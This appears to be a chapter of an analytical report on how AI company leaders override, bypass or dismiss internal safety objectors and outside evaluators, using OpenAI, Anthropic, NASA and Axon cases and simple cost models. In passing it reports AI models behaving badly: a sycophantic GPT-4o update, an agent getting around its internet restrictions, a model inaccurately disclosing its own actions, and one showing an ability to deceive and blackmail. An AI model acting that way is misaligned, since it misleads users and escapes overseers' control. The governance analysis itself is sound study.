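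OpenAI disclosed on 2 May that some expert testers had told it before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the results of its standard tests looked good, and the small share of users who had tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. The company had no test for sycophancy that could have quantified the testers' concern. It launched the model on the basis of the test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

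The testers' objection was advisory, and it was weak because they couldn't say exactly what was wrong. Calling the release reckless would be unfair without knowing how often testers feel that something is off about a model that then causes no trouble. If that happens at half of all launches, a company that always listened would hold back half its models needlessly.

Overriding the testers led to an embarrassing week for OpenAI and the withdrawal of the update. In response, the company also promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the measurements look good, which strengthens the position of future objectors. The public knows about the testers only because OpenAI chose to mention them. If users had been happy with the update, the objection would probably have stayed in a testing document, and OpenAI would have faced no consequences for overriding it.

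### Skipping the review

A leader who expects a review to go badly may prefer to avoid it. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint safety board to approve such deployments, but it had not approved this one. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had.

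OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. In December 2022, Altman briefed them for hours without mentioning it. As director Tasha McCauley was leaving the meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about the breach in India. Accounts differ on what Altman himself knew. Madhyamam reports that the test was not disclosed to OpenAI's leadership at the time, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*'s Keach Hagey, lists it among the things Altman failed to tell the board. Somebody at OpenAI presumably knew enough about the test to advise against it.

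Skipping the board seems not to have hurt Microsoft in the short run. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the review requirement was "kind of completely ignored". The two companies stayed partners, and OpenAI released GPT-4 the following March.

But the India test was one of several such episodes. That same winter, Altman told the board that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, found that it had approved only one. According to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, Altman told her in 2023, before the release of GPT-4 Turbo, that the company's lawyers had cleared the model to bypass the safety board. She repeated this account under oath in the Musk lawsuit, and when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat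 of Perjury*. She had checked with the general counsel at the time, and he replied that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. An OpenAI representative has since called the matter "not a big deal".

These episodes helped to convince the directors that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, and in November 2023 they dismissed him. Losing the job is about the worst penalty a chief executive can face, but Altman got his back in less than five days. Investors wanted him to return, and most of the staff threatened to leave too. Three of the directors who had removed him then lost their own seats.

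In its public explanation, the board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. It did not mention a skipped safety review, which might have brought the staff to its side. Even a fuller explanation might not have changed their minds, because many employees stood to make a great deal of money from a share sale that depended on Altman's return. But the directors never found out, because they were asking staff to be angry about events that few of them had heard of. Keeping an override secret can therefore protect a leader even after the board discovers it.

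The courts didn't penalize Altman either. Murati's testimony became public in May 2026, about three years after the conversation. Later that month the jury rejected Musk's suit, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle whether anybody bypassed a review. The case does show that the facts can take years to emerge and may have little effect when they do.

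A company can also hold the review but leave too little time for it. A report in the Sun Journal said some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressure in spring 2024 to rush a new testing procedure because leaders had already set a May launch date for the original GPT-4o. OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the model before the testing began. The three people who described the pressure spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. A rushed review is harder to detect than a skipped one because it leaves much the same record as a careful review.

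### Redefining what needs review

If a rule says which models need a review, a leader can release a model without one by deciding that the rule doesn't cover it. Security researchers raised concerns about GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without the usual system card. CyberScoop quoted the scope of OpenAI's framework, which covers a deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. It also cited a 2023 post in which OpenAI had committed to prioritizing safety testing only for models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time.

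Both limits are sensible. A company that fully reviewed every minor model would have less time for the dangerous ones, and GPT-4.1 may well have been no more dangerous than models already on sale. But under such rules, whoever decides early on that a model is ordinary has more power over its release than the reviewers, who never see it. An employee who disagrees must first argue for a review, without any review results as evidence.

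OpenAI's April 2025 revision also explicitly removed persuasion from the dangers its framework covers. The company presented the revision as a focus on the "specific risks that matter most". As with Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, an employee worried about a manipulative model could still object, but could no longer cite a threshold.

No public evidence links either the scope rule or the removal of persuasion to a particular objection, so both may have been routine revisions. If a leader uses a rule change to override somebody, nobody can accuse the company of hiding the change, because it has published the new rule. A few specialists and reporters notice, usually within weeks. The staff member who would have objected under the old rule may not have been hired yet.

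### Reorganising the reviewers

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose job grew to cover both safety and much of the company's research, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head under Glaese.

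Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained in a memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. He said in a statement that the change would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. His argument is a serious one, because safety staff who first see a model a week before launch can only ask for a delay, while those who work alongside the researchers can get a problem fixed months earlier, when it is easier to fix and nobody has to be overruled.

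Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* set out the opposing case, that a separate safety team can act as a counterweight to people whose job is to make models more capable. An executive who answers for both can settle a dispute between them before anybody above her knows about it. She might settle it in favour of safety, and Glaese's background in alignment makes that more likely, but the chief executive and the board will hear of fewer disagreements either way.

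The whole company learns of a reorganisation immediately, and the press learned of this one within days, but it did OpenAI little measurable harm. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, placed it in a long line of safety departures and disbanded teams. OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024 and its Mission Alignment team earlier in 2026. But companies reorganise often, and Tom's Guide rightly warned against assuming that everybody who left shared a complaint. Heidecke gave no public reason connecting his departure to a disputed release, so outsiders have little to hold against the company.

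### Dismissing the objector

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and had recently posted publicly about AI safety.

OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking its rules on confidential information. It told AFP that an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. A week later, after the researchers had published their side, the company repeated the charge and added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Scripps News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It did not specify what information it meant.

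Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the attack. He wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In their joint letter, the researchers described Balesni's work across several companies to preserve that kind of monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

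According to The Standard, the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates models. Both sides therefore agree that contact with evaluators was part of the problem, but they disagree about whether it broke a rule and whether enforcing the rule was the real motive.

The researchers' earlier posts give OpenAI's account some support. On 10 September, Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. If OpenAI had wanted to punish public criticism, it could have done so weeks earlier. But a company that dismisses its main contact with an evaluator for talking to the evaluator, and won't say what he did wrong, can hardly expect people to take its word. Confidentiality may prevent OpenAI from publishing the details,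 but a manager could still have given them to Korbak.

Nobody has publicly named a release that the three were trying to stop, so even by their own account this was not an ordinary override. If Korbak is right, OpenAI removed people whose objections might have affected many later releases, but if OpenAI is right, it enforced a rule on information at a terrible moment. Both accounts would be partly true if OpenAI enforced a genuine rule more strictly against people it found troublesome, though that would be extremely hard to prove.

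The remaining staff have to guess at the motive, whatever it was. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. He is an interested party relaying anonymous fears, but the incentive he describes doesn't depend on his honesty. Employees who don't know which conversations three colleagues lost their jobs over have good reason to have fewer of them. OpenAI's leaders would then miss warnings without knowing it.

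OpenAI faced more visible consequences within about a week. It had to defend itself in public more than once, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. The researchers also addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, which holds the company's formal veto, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. A dismissed objector has less to lose by writing such a letter than an employee does. OpenAI had faced much milder consequences for a similar step in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it wasn't clear what they had supposedly leaked.

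### An objection that OpenAI honoured

On 28 September, three days before it confirmed the dismissals, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model planned for October. This is presumably the kind of decision its safety staff hope for. Jain, by then head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it had failed to disclose its actions accurately, though it had improved in other ways and was less likely to give up on a hard task.

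It isn't publicly known who decided to cancel the launch. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* relayed that OpenAI dropped it after researchers flagged the model's behaviour, but did not name who accepted their finding. It could have been Altman, his delegate or the Safety and Security Committee. If the test results persuaded Altman, the case shows that OpenAI's managers can take advice, but if the committee compelled him to cancel, it is the most important known use of an internal veto at an AI company. Jain's part in the cancellation at least suggests that the July reorganisation had not silenced the safety teams.

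The objection also came at an unusually good time. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Releasing a model that misreported its own actions would have given Florida strong evidence for its case. Both *p* and *L* in the earlier rule were very high.

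OpenAI had less to gain from releasing the model than it might seem. It had another product to sell, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, which it launched at its developer conference the next day, and it planned to train the shelved model further. Holding back still had drawbacks. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the announcement, and OpenAI lost the chance to show its best model to the developers at the conference.

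The company then made up some of what it had lost. In October, Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, told British MPs that the decision was evidence that OpenAI "takes safety really seriously", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He said the model "didn't refuse enough", a slightly different reason from Jain's. Companies can get this kind of credit only for objections they honour in public. The delays Kolter's committee had obtained brought OpenAI no goodwill until he described them in court.

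### Is silence the cheapest?

The history of the India test suggests that a leader should override objections quietly, but whether that is true depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose that an open override always does the leader 10 units of harm, through arguments and bad feeling. A silent one does no harm if nobody discovers it and 60 units if somebody does. The silent override then does less harm on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 10/60, or about 17%. At a 10% chance, it does an average of 6 units.

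Silently overriding objectors is much less attractive as a habit. A leader who does it five times, with a 10% chance of discovery each time, has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of having at least one override discovered. People who find one skipped review tend to look for others. If one discovery exposes all five and the damage adds up to 300, the expected damage is 0.41 × 300, or about 123, compared with 50 for five open overrides. This is roughly what happened to Altman with his first board, whose members could probably have forgiven any one of the episodes.

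The known cases are a poor guide to the average damage a leader suffers, because they leave out overrides that stayed secret. If leaders secretly overrode objectors 100 times, and the ten overrides that people discovered each did 60 units of damage while the rest did none, somebody studying those ten would put the average at 60, when it was really 6. Overrides that end in visible harm are also more likely to be discovered, which exaggerates the apparent damage further. Some damage goes unnoticed, such as when an engineer who knew about a skipped review takes another job and never explains why, but that probably doesn't make up the difference. The India test did become public, and nobody has shown that it had any worse consequence for Microsoft than an awkward correction.

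Griffin could keep relying on Scolese and O'Connor because he had overruled them openly. A leader who secretly bypasses an adviser has to keep hiding it from them, and Altman ended up with a chief technology officer who was checking his statements with the general counsel.

A leader who wants the fewest repercussions would therefore do better to change the rule than to break it in secret. If the secret gets out, the cover-up becomes part of the offence. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in a published document that gave a reason, and no known objector had to be overruled, deceived or dismissed.

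## When does resigning in protest change a decision?

Christopher Scolese and Bryan O'Connor stayed at NASA after Griffin overruled them. They could have resigned, and so can an overruled safety officer at an AI company, but the threat of resigning puts more pressure on an organization than the resignation itself. Once the officer leaves, the company has already lost her, and holding back the model won't bring her back unless she offers to return. Her departure can then affect the decision only through other people, such as colleagues who may follow her, or customers and politicians who conclude that something is wrong.

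### Why officials stay

Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck examined 389 resignations from senior US government posts for *Resignation in Protest* (1975) and found that fewer than one in ten of these officials had left with a public statement of disagreement. JURIST's *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (2017) concluded from the book that anyone who wants to work at a high level in Washington again should not resign in protest. Weisband and Franck contrasted this with Britain, where a minister who resigns keeps a seat in Parliament, can explain the disagreement there, and often returns to office later. In the game described earlier, leaving is worth more to the British minister, so the threat to leave is more credible. British civil servants have no such seat to fall back on, including Alexandra Hall Hall, who gave up her post as Brexit counsellor at the embassy in Washington and described the decision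 in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2021).

Hirschman thought that career worries only partly explained why officials don't resign. A customer who stops buying a bad car is rid of it, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. She may therefore stay, hoping to have some influence, and the worse the policy gets, the more important staying seems. Hirschman suspected that many officials used this argument to excuse their love of being near power. He also thought it was sometimes right, because a government on a dangerous course needs a few sensible people inside when the crisis comes. A safety researcher who fears that AI will kill everybody is in the same position as the official, since quitting doesn't take her out of danger.

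People who stay and object can also lose influence. Hirschman described how this happened to doubters about the Vietnam War in President Johnson's administration, who became official dissenters. Their colleagues let them speak and felt better for having heard the other side, but everyone knew in advance what they would say and could discount it.

Protest resignations seem to have become more common since then. Clark (2022) found in *Should We Stay or Should We Go* that more than a hundred federal officials resigned on principle during the first Trump administration. Another 72 resigned publicly in protest in the months after the second began, according to CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*. These are small numbers for a government with about two million civilian employees, and neither count shows how many of the disputed decisions changed.

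A leader can often get around a resignation by asking the next person in line. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. Richardson resigned, his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left, and Robert Bork, the third in line, dismissed Cox that evening. But the public was furious, and members of Congress began to talk seriously about impeachment. Within two weeks, Nixon had agreed to hand over the tapes Cox had wanted, and his administration had appointed a new prosecutor. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had refused a single order that the public could easily understand, and Congress had the power to remove Nixon for giving it.

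### What investors learn from a departing director

Directors' resignations are easier to study, because US rules require listed companies to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement. The company must describe the disagreement within four business days and publish any letter the director sends about it. Researchers can then run an event study, which compares the share price after the news with what it would probably have been otherwise. If the market rises by 1% and a company that normally moves with the market falls by 2%, the news accounts for a loss of about 3%, or $30 billion for a company worth $1 trillion, provided nothing else affected its share price that day.

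In *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (2017), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Angie Low and René Stulz studied surprise departures of independent directors, including those who gave no reason. Companies that lost a director this way later had worse share returns and operating results, and were more likely to restate their accounts and face securities fraud suits. The simplest explanation is that some directors saw trouble coming and left. If so, their departures were warnings of the trouble, not causes of it, but they evidently did not prevent it.

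A leader still has reason to dislike such a warning, because investors who know the pattern may sell when a director leaves. Their selling raises *L* in the earlier rule.

### A threat by almost everybody

People who are thinking of leaving often wait to see what others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on one person. Suppose a company has 100 unhappy employees. The first will leave whatever happens, the second will leave if one other person does, the third if two others do, and so on. All 100 leave. If the second employee instead needs to see two departures, only the first leaves. Management concludes that it had one troublemaker, although the staff are almost as unhappy as in the first case.

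An open letter can avoid this problem, because people can see how many colleagues have signed before anyone gives up a salary. OpenAI's staff used one in November 2023 against a board that had just used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive.

Four of the six directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board. Brockman resigned that day, and three senior researchers followed him. Over the weekend the directors discussed Altman's return, but on Sunday night they chose Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

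On Monday, about 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit and join Sam Altman and Greg Brockman at Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated the two men. Their letter said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 employees, over 90% of the staff, soon signed. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board.

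The staff had no vote on who ran OpenAI, but they could leave together for a rich company and keep the same boss and colleagues. Without them, the directors would have controlled very little. Some employees probably signed because their colleagues did, and some may never have meant to go, but the directors had no safe way to find out how many would leave.

Staff can threaten to resign to defeat a formal power as well as to support one. In 2023, 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in support of Altman, the chief executive, whose return also protected the share sale. If they had threatened to leave because he had ignored a safety veto, the veto would have been nearly impossible to override. Anyone with a formal veto at OpenAI has to consider what staff would do if it blocked a model they were proud of and expected to make them rich.

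### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an outside AI ethics board in 2018. The board could only advise, but in 2019 Axon took its advice and agreed not to put face recognition on its cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of a drone that could fire a Taser.

A few weeks after the vote, on 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced it had begun to develop Taser drones and suggested stationing them in schools. The ethics board objected publicly the same day. On 5 June Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, said the company was pausing the project. Nine of the board's 12 members published their joint resignation on 6 June.

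Given those dates, the published resignation can't have caused the pause. But when Smith announced the pause, he also said he regretted that some members had chosen to withdraw, so he already knew they were leaving. Their private decision to leave may well have influenced him, though the public reaction to the idea of armed drones in schools had been harsh enough to explain the pause by itself.

Nine members resigned but only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one who had supported it left too. The members complained that Axon had made the announcement after they pleaded with it not to, and pausing the drone did not address that complaint. Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council, and in 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a maker of small indoor drones for police. Smith continued to promote the idea of armed drones. The objectors had won a delay, but most of them had left and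 were no longer in a position to argue for another.

### From Leike to Robinson

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024, a few days after the company launched GPT-4o. He said that safety had lost out to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). Sutskever left the same week. On 28 May OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee, which now holds the company's formal veto, and Altman was one of its first members. Leike's departure may have led the board to act sooner, but it announced the committee along with the news that OpenAI had started training its next frontier model, which was a good reason to create the committee even if he had stayed.

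Leike also made it easier for others to speak out. According to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024), the two exits spurred former employees to act, and in June a group of them published an open letter asking AI companies to be more transparent and to protect whistleblowers better. Several current employees endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation.

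Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had already obtained a more definite result. OpenAI required departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it if they wanted to keep their vested shares. Kokotajlo quit in April and refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He then helped a reporter expose the rule, and within a week of the story OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce it. He had objected to one written rule that OpenAI could hardly defend in public, and OpenAI gave up far less by dropping it than it would have by holding back a model.

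Some objectors explain their reasons less clearly. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he did not specify why he was leaving, so even a sympathetic chief executive could not have known what to change. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned that week over advertising in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026). She objected to a specific decision, but OpenAI was already carrying it out. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's robotics leader, left over the company's agreement to put models on a classified Pentagon network. OpenAI has since clarified its limits on military use, according to a post on home.social's *#resigned* page, but no public evidence links the change to her resignation.

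Jacob Coxon got far more attention than any of them. He had worked on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he had resigned and was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a statement quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there vested. People are more likely to believe a warning from someone who gave something up to make it, although Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI.

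Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thought that Coxon had done much the same as earlier researchers whose warnings went largely unnoticed outside their community, but that the Hugging Face attack and a run of mathematical breakthroughs had since made the public more willing to worry.

One Anthropic employee then wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public," according to Isaac and Conger's *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*. Some AI workers urged their executives to pause development, and Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was willing to slow down alongside rivals. On 12 September, Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier.

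Two chief executives changed their positions within four days of Coxon's resignation, but my best guess is that Coxon affected when Amodei published his essay and how warmly people received it, and had little effect on what was in it. The essay did not mention Coxon, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out. Amodei said he had been convinced by how fast AI had progressed since the middle of the year and by the attack on Hugging Face. In August, a source had told Axios that the attack had already changed thinking inside the labs (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The essay was also 3,800 words long and set out a three-step plan, so Amodei had probably started it before Coxon posted anything. He later told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Mint's *'World has to work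 together...'*. He therefore had no obvious wish to play down the connection, though a chief executive might not want to teach his staff that resigning works.

Coxon didn't try to stop a particular model. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he worried about what it would do under pressure later. He wanted companies to coordinate and perhaps pause improvements for a time, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported. He also acknowledged that his leaving alone would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 less than three weeks later.

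David Robinson's essay on why he had quit OpenAI can't have caused the company to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI cancelled the launch on 28 September, and *The Atlantic* published the essay on 3 October. Newspapers were covering the cancellation that same week, which could lead readers to think the essay prompted it. Robinson may have argued against the model inside the company earlier, but nobody has said so publicly.

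According to Voice of Sikkim, Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 frontier releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing models, finding problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slower planning. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes him as writing, "I believe that we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws." Delaying one model would not have met that objection. OpenAI, which had held back a model five days earlier, replied that it does so when it needs to.

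### Objecting without leaving

In November 2026 the objections came from people who had not publicly left. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

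Two dozen sources aren't enough to show how many of the companies' thousands of employees agree, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter. Still, these employees are better placed to influence a decision than Leike or Hitzig were, because they are objecting before the release and there may be enough of them to matter. But they haven't made a shared public demand about a named model. Without one, OpenAI could reply that it had adopted safety requirements that might slow releases, and Anthropic that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Both replies may be true, but neither commits a company to anything about a particular release.

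Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". After the Hugging Face attack, that is a good objection to the compromise some staff favour.

Politicians noticed the report at once. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anthropic's shares, which had recently begun trading, also fell below their offer price for the first time that morning. An event study would have to separate the effect of the report from that of other news, including the previous day's news about the chip maker Nvidia. Even if the report pushed the shares down, it isn't obvious what Anthropic's leaders should conclude, because investors may have feared either a dangerous release or a lack of new products to sell. Fear about a lack of new products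 gives a chief executive a reason to release the model.

### What a credible threat would need

The invented company in the earlier example gains $200 million from a month's head start. Suppose that 30 of its engineers threaten to resign if it releases the model now, and that each departure would cost it $10 million in delays and hiring. If the chief executive thinks only a quarter would leave, the expected loss is 30 × 0.25 × $10 million = $75 million, and the company releases the model. If a rival then offers all 30 jobs and the chief executive expects 90% to leave, the expected loss rises to $270 million and the company delays the release. With ten engineers instead of 30, the expected loss would be only $90 million even with the job offers, and the company would release the model.

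The $10 million reflects how hard the engineers are to replace. If losing each one cost $1 million instead, all 30 could leave without changing the decision. This is a particular problem for safety staff, because a company can launch a model more easily without one of its safety researchers than without the people who know how to train it. Coxon's old colleagues in pretraining could therefore make a stronger threat than Robinson's old colleagues, even though Robinson's knew more about the safety reports.

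Whether people who resign have somewhere to go also depends on their objection. An engineer who thinks one company is reckless can join another. But if she thinks, as Coxon does, that the whole industry is moving too fast, she has to give up her career as well as her job. Executives know that fewer people will do this.

The 30 engineers must also say which release they oppose and what would satisfy them. A chief executive can meet the demand "Hold this model until the outside evaluators have had 20 working days" by accepting a delay of known length. A chief executive who can't tell what would make the engineers stay has nothing to gain by waiting. The engineers must make their demand before the launch, while the company still has the $200 million to gain. Afterwards they can ask for a withdrawal, as users in effect did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but by then rivals have seen the model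 and the company has had some of the benefit.

### Who is left to object

If a threat to resign fails and the objectors leave, any opponents who remain are weaker. Hirschman argued that something similar happened to Nigeria's railways, where the customers most likely to complain switched to road transport instead. In an advisory group that splits five to four against a release, one objector's resignation produces a tie, and replacing that person with a supporter of the release produces a majority in favour.

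By August 2024, at least eight more researchers had left OpenAI after Leike and Sutskever, including John Schulman, a co-founder (Fortune, 2024). They didn't all leave over safety, but OpenAI still lost their judgement. Researchers who leave may still use that judgement elsewhere. A year after his resignation, Leike was leading safety efforts at Anthropic (Axios, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail*, 2025), where he could influence a rival's releases.

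Resigning in protest can also harm other work. In January 2026, several federal prosecutors in Minnesota resigned after senior Justice Department officials pressed for a criminal investigation of a woman whose wife had been killed by an immigration agent, according to *New York Times* reporting collected by the Revolving Door Project. Two of them, Joseph Thompson and his deputy Harry Jacobs, had been overseeing a sprawling, unrelated fraud investigation.

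Unlike Coxon, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did not resign. The day after Coxon's announcement, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right, that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Because he stayed, he can still object to the next model from inside the company. But he could also become the kind of official dissenter Hirschman described, whose colleagues listen respectfully but go ahead as planned.

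## What does it cost to release a model that an outside evaluator will not endorse?

Outside evaluators have no veto, so a developer that releases a model without their endorsement loses something only if customers, investors, reporters or officials think worse of the model as a result. Whether they should depends on how often evaluators endorse models and what else could explain a missing endorsement.

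### When a missing certificate is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why buyers may treat a missing certificate as a sign of low quality. Suppose products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and each seller knows its own product's quality and can get a truthful certificate for free. Buyers would at first pay 50, the average, for a product without a certificate, so sellers with products above 50 show their certificates to get a higher price. Buyers then realize that the remaining products average only 25, so sellers above 25 show their certificates too. This continues until only the worst seller has no reason to show one.

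The argument works only if buyers are sure that a seller without a certificate could have shown one. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when some sellers have no certificate to show, others can hide bad ones. If half of the products in the example have never been assessed, for reasons unrelated to quality, the price of an uncertified product settles at about 41 instead of falling to 0. Sellers with certificates below 41 hide them, and buyers can't tell these sellers from those whose products were never assessed.

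An endorsement of an AI model is closer to a yes or no, but the reasoning is similar. Suppose that one model in ten is unsound, and that an evaluator endorses 90% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 models, the evaluator would not endorse 90 of the 900 sound ones and 80 of the 100 unsound ones. A customer who learns that a model lacks an endorsement should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it is unsound from 10% to 80/(80 + 90), or about 47%.

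Now suppose the evaluator never looks at half of the models. The 500 it skips include 450 sound models and 50 unsound ones. Of the 500 it examines, it declines to endorse 45 sound models and 40 unsound ones. In total, 585 models lack an endorsement, and only 90 of them, about 15%, are unsound.

This difference can determine whether a customer buys the model. A customer who gains 20 from a sound model and loses 100 from an unsound one should buy if the chance that it is unsound is below one in six, or about 17%. At 15%, the customer still buys, and the developer loses nothing by having no endorsement. But if the evaluator states publicly that it tested the model and won't endorse it, the customer knows that the model isn't one of the 500 untested ones. The chance that it is unsound goes back up to 47%, and the customer doesn't buy.

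Endorsements also have to be common for a missing one to be strong evidence against a model. If a cautious evaluator endorses only 10% of sound models and 2% of unsound ones, a missing endorsement raises the chance that a model is unsound from 10% to only about 11%, even when everybody knows the evaluator tested it.

Buyers may not take a missing endorsement as a bad sign. Film studios sometimes keep a film from critics until it opens. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012) that such films took more at the US box office than similar films that critics had seen in advance. Many filmgoers apparently did not consider why there were no reviews.

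A bigger difficulty in applying Grossman's argument to AI is that it assumes buyers themselves suffer from bad quality. Somebody who buys a car with bad brakes could be hurt in it, but a company that buys a model to write software is unlikely to be the victim when a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital. The company may reasonably care about an evaluator's doubts about reliability and ignore the same evaluator's doubts about biological weapons.

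### Who gets tested before release

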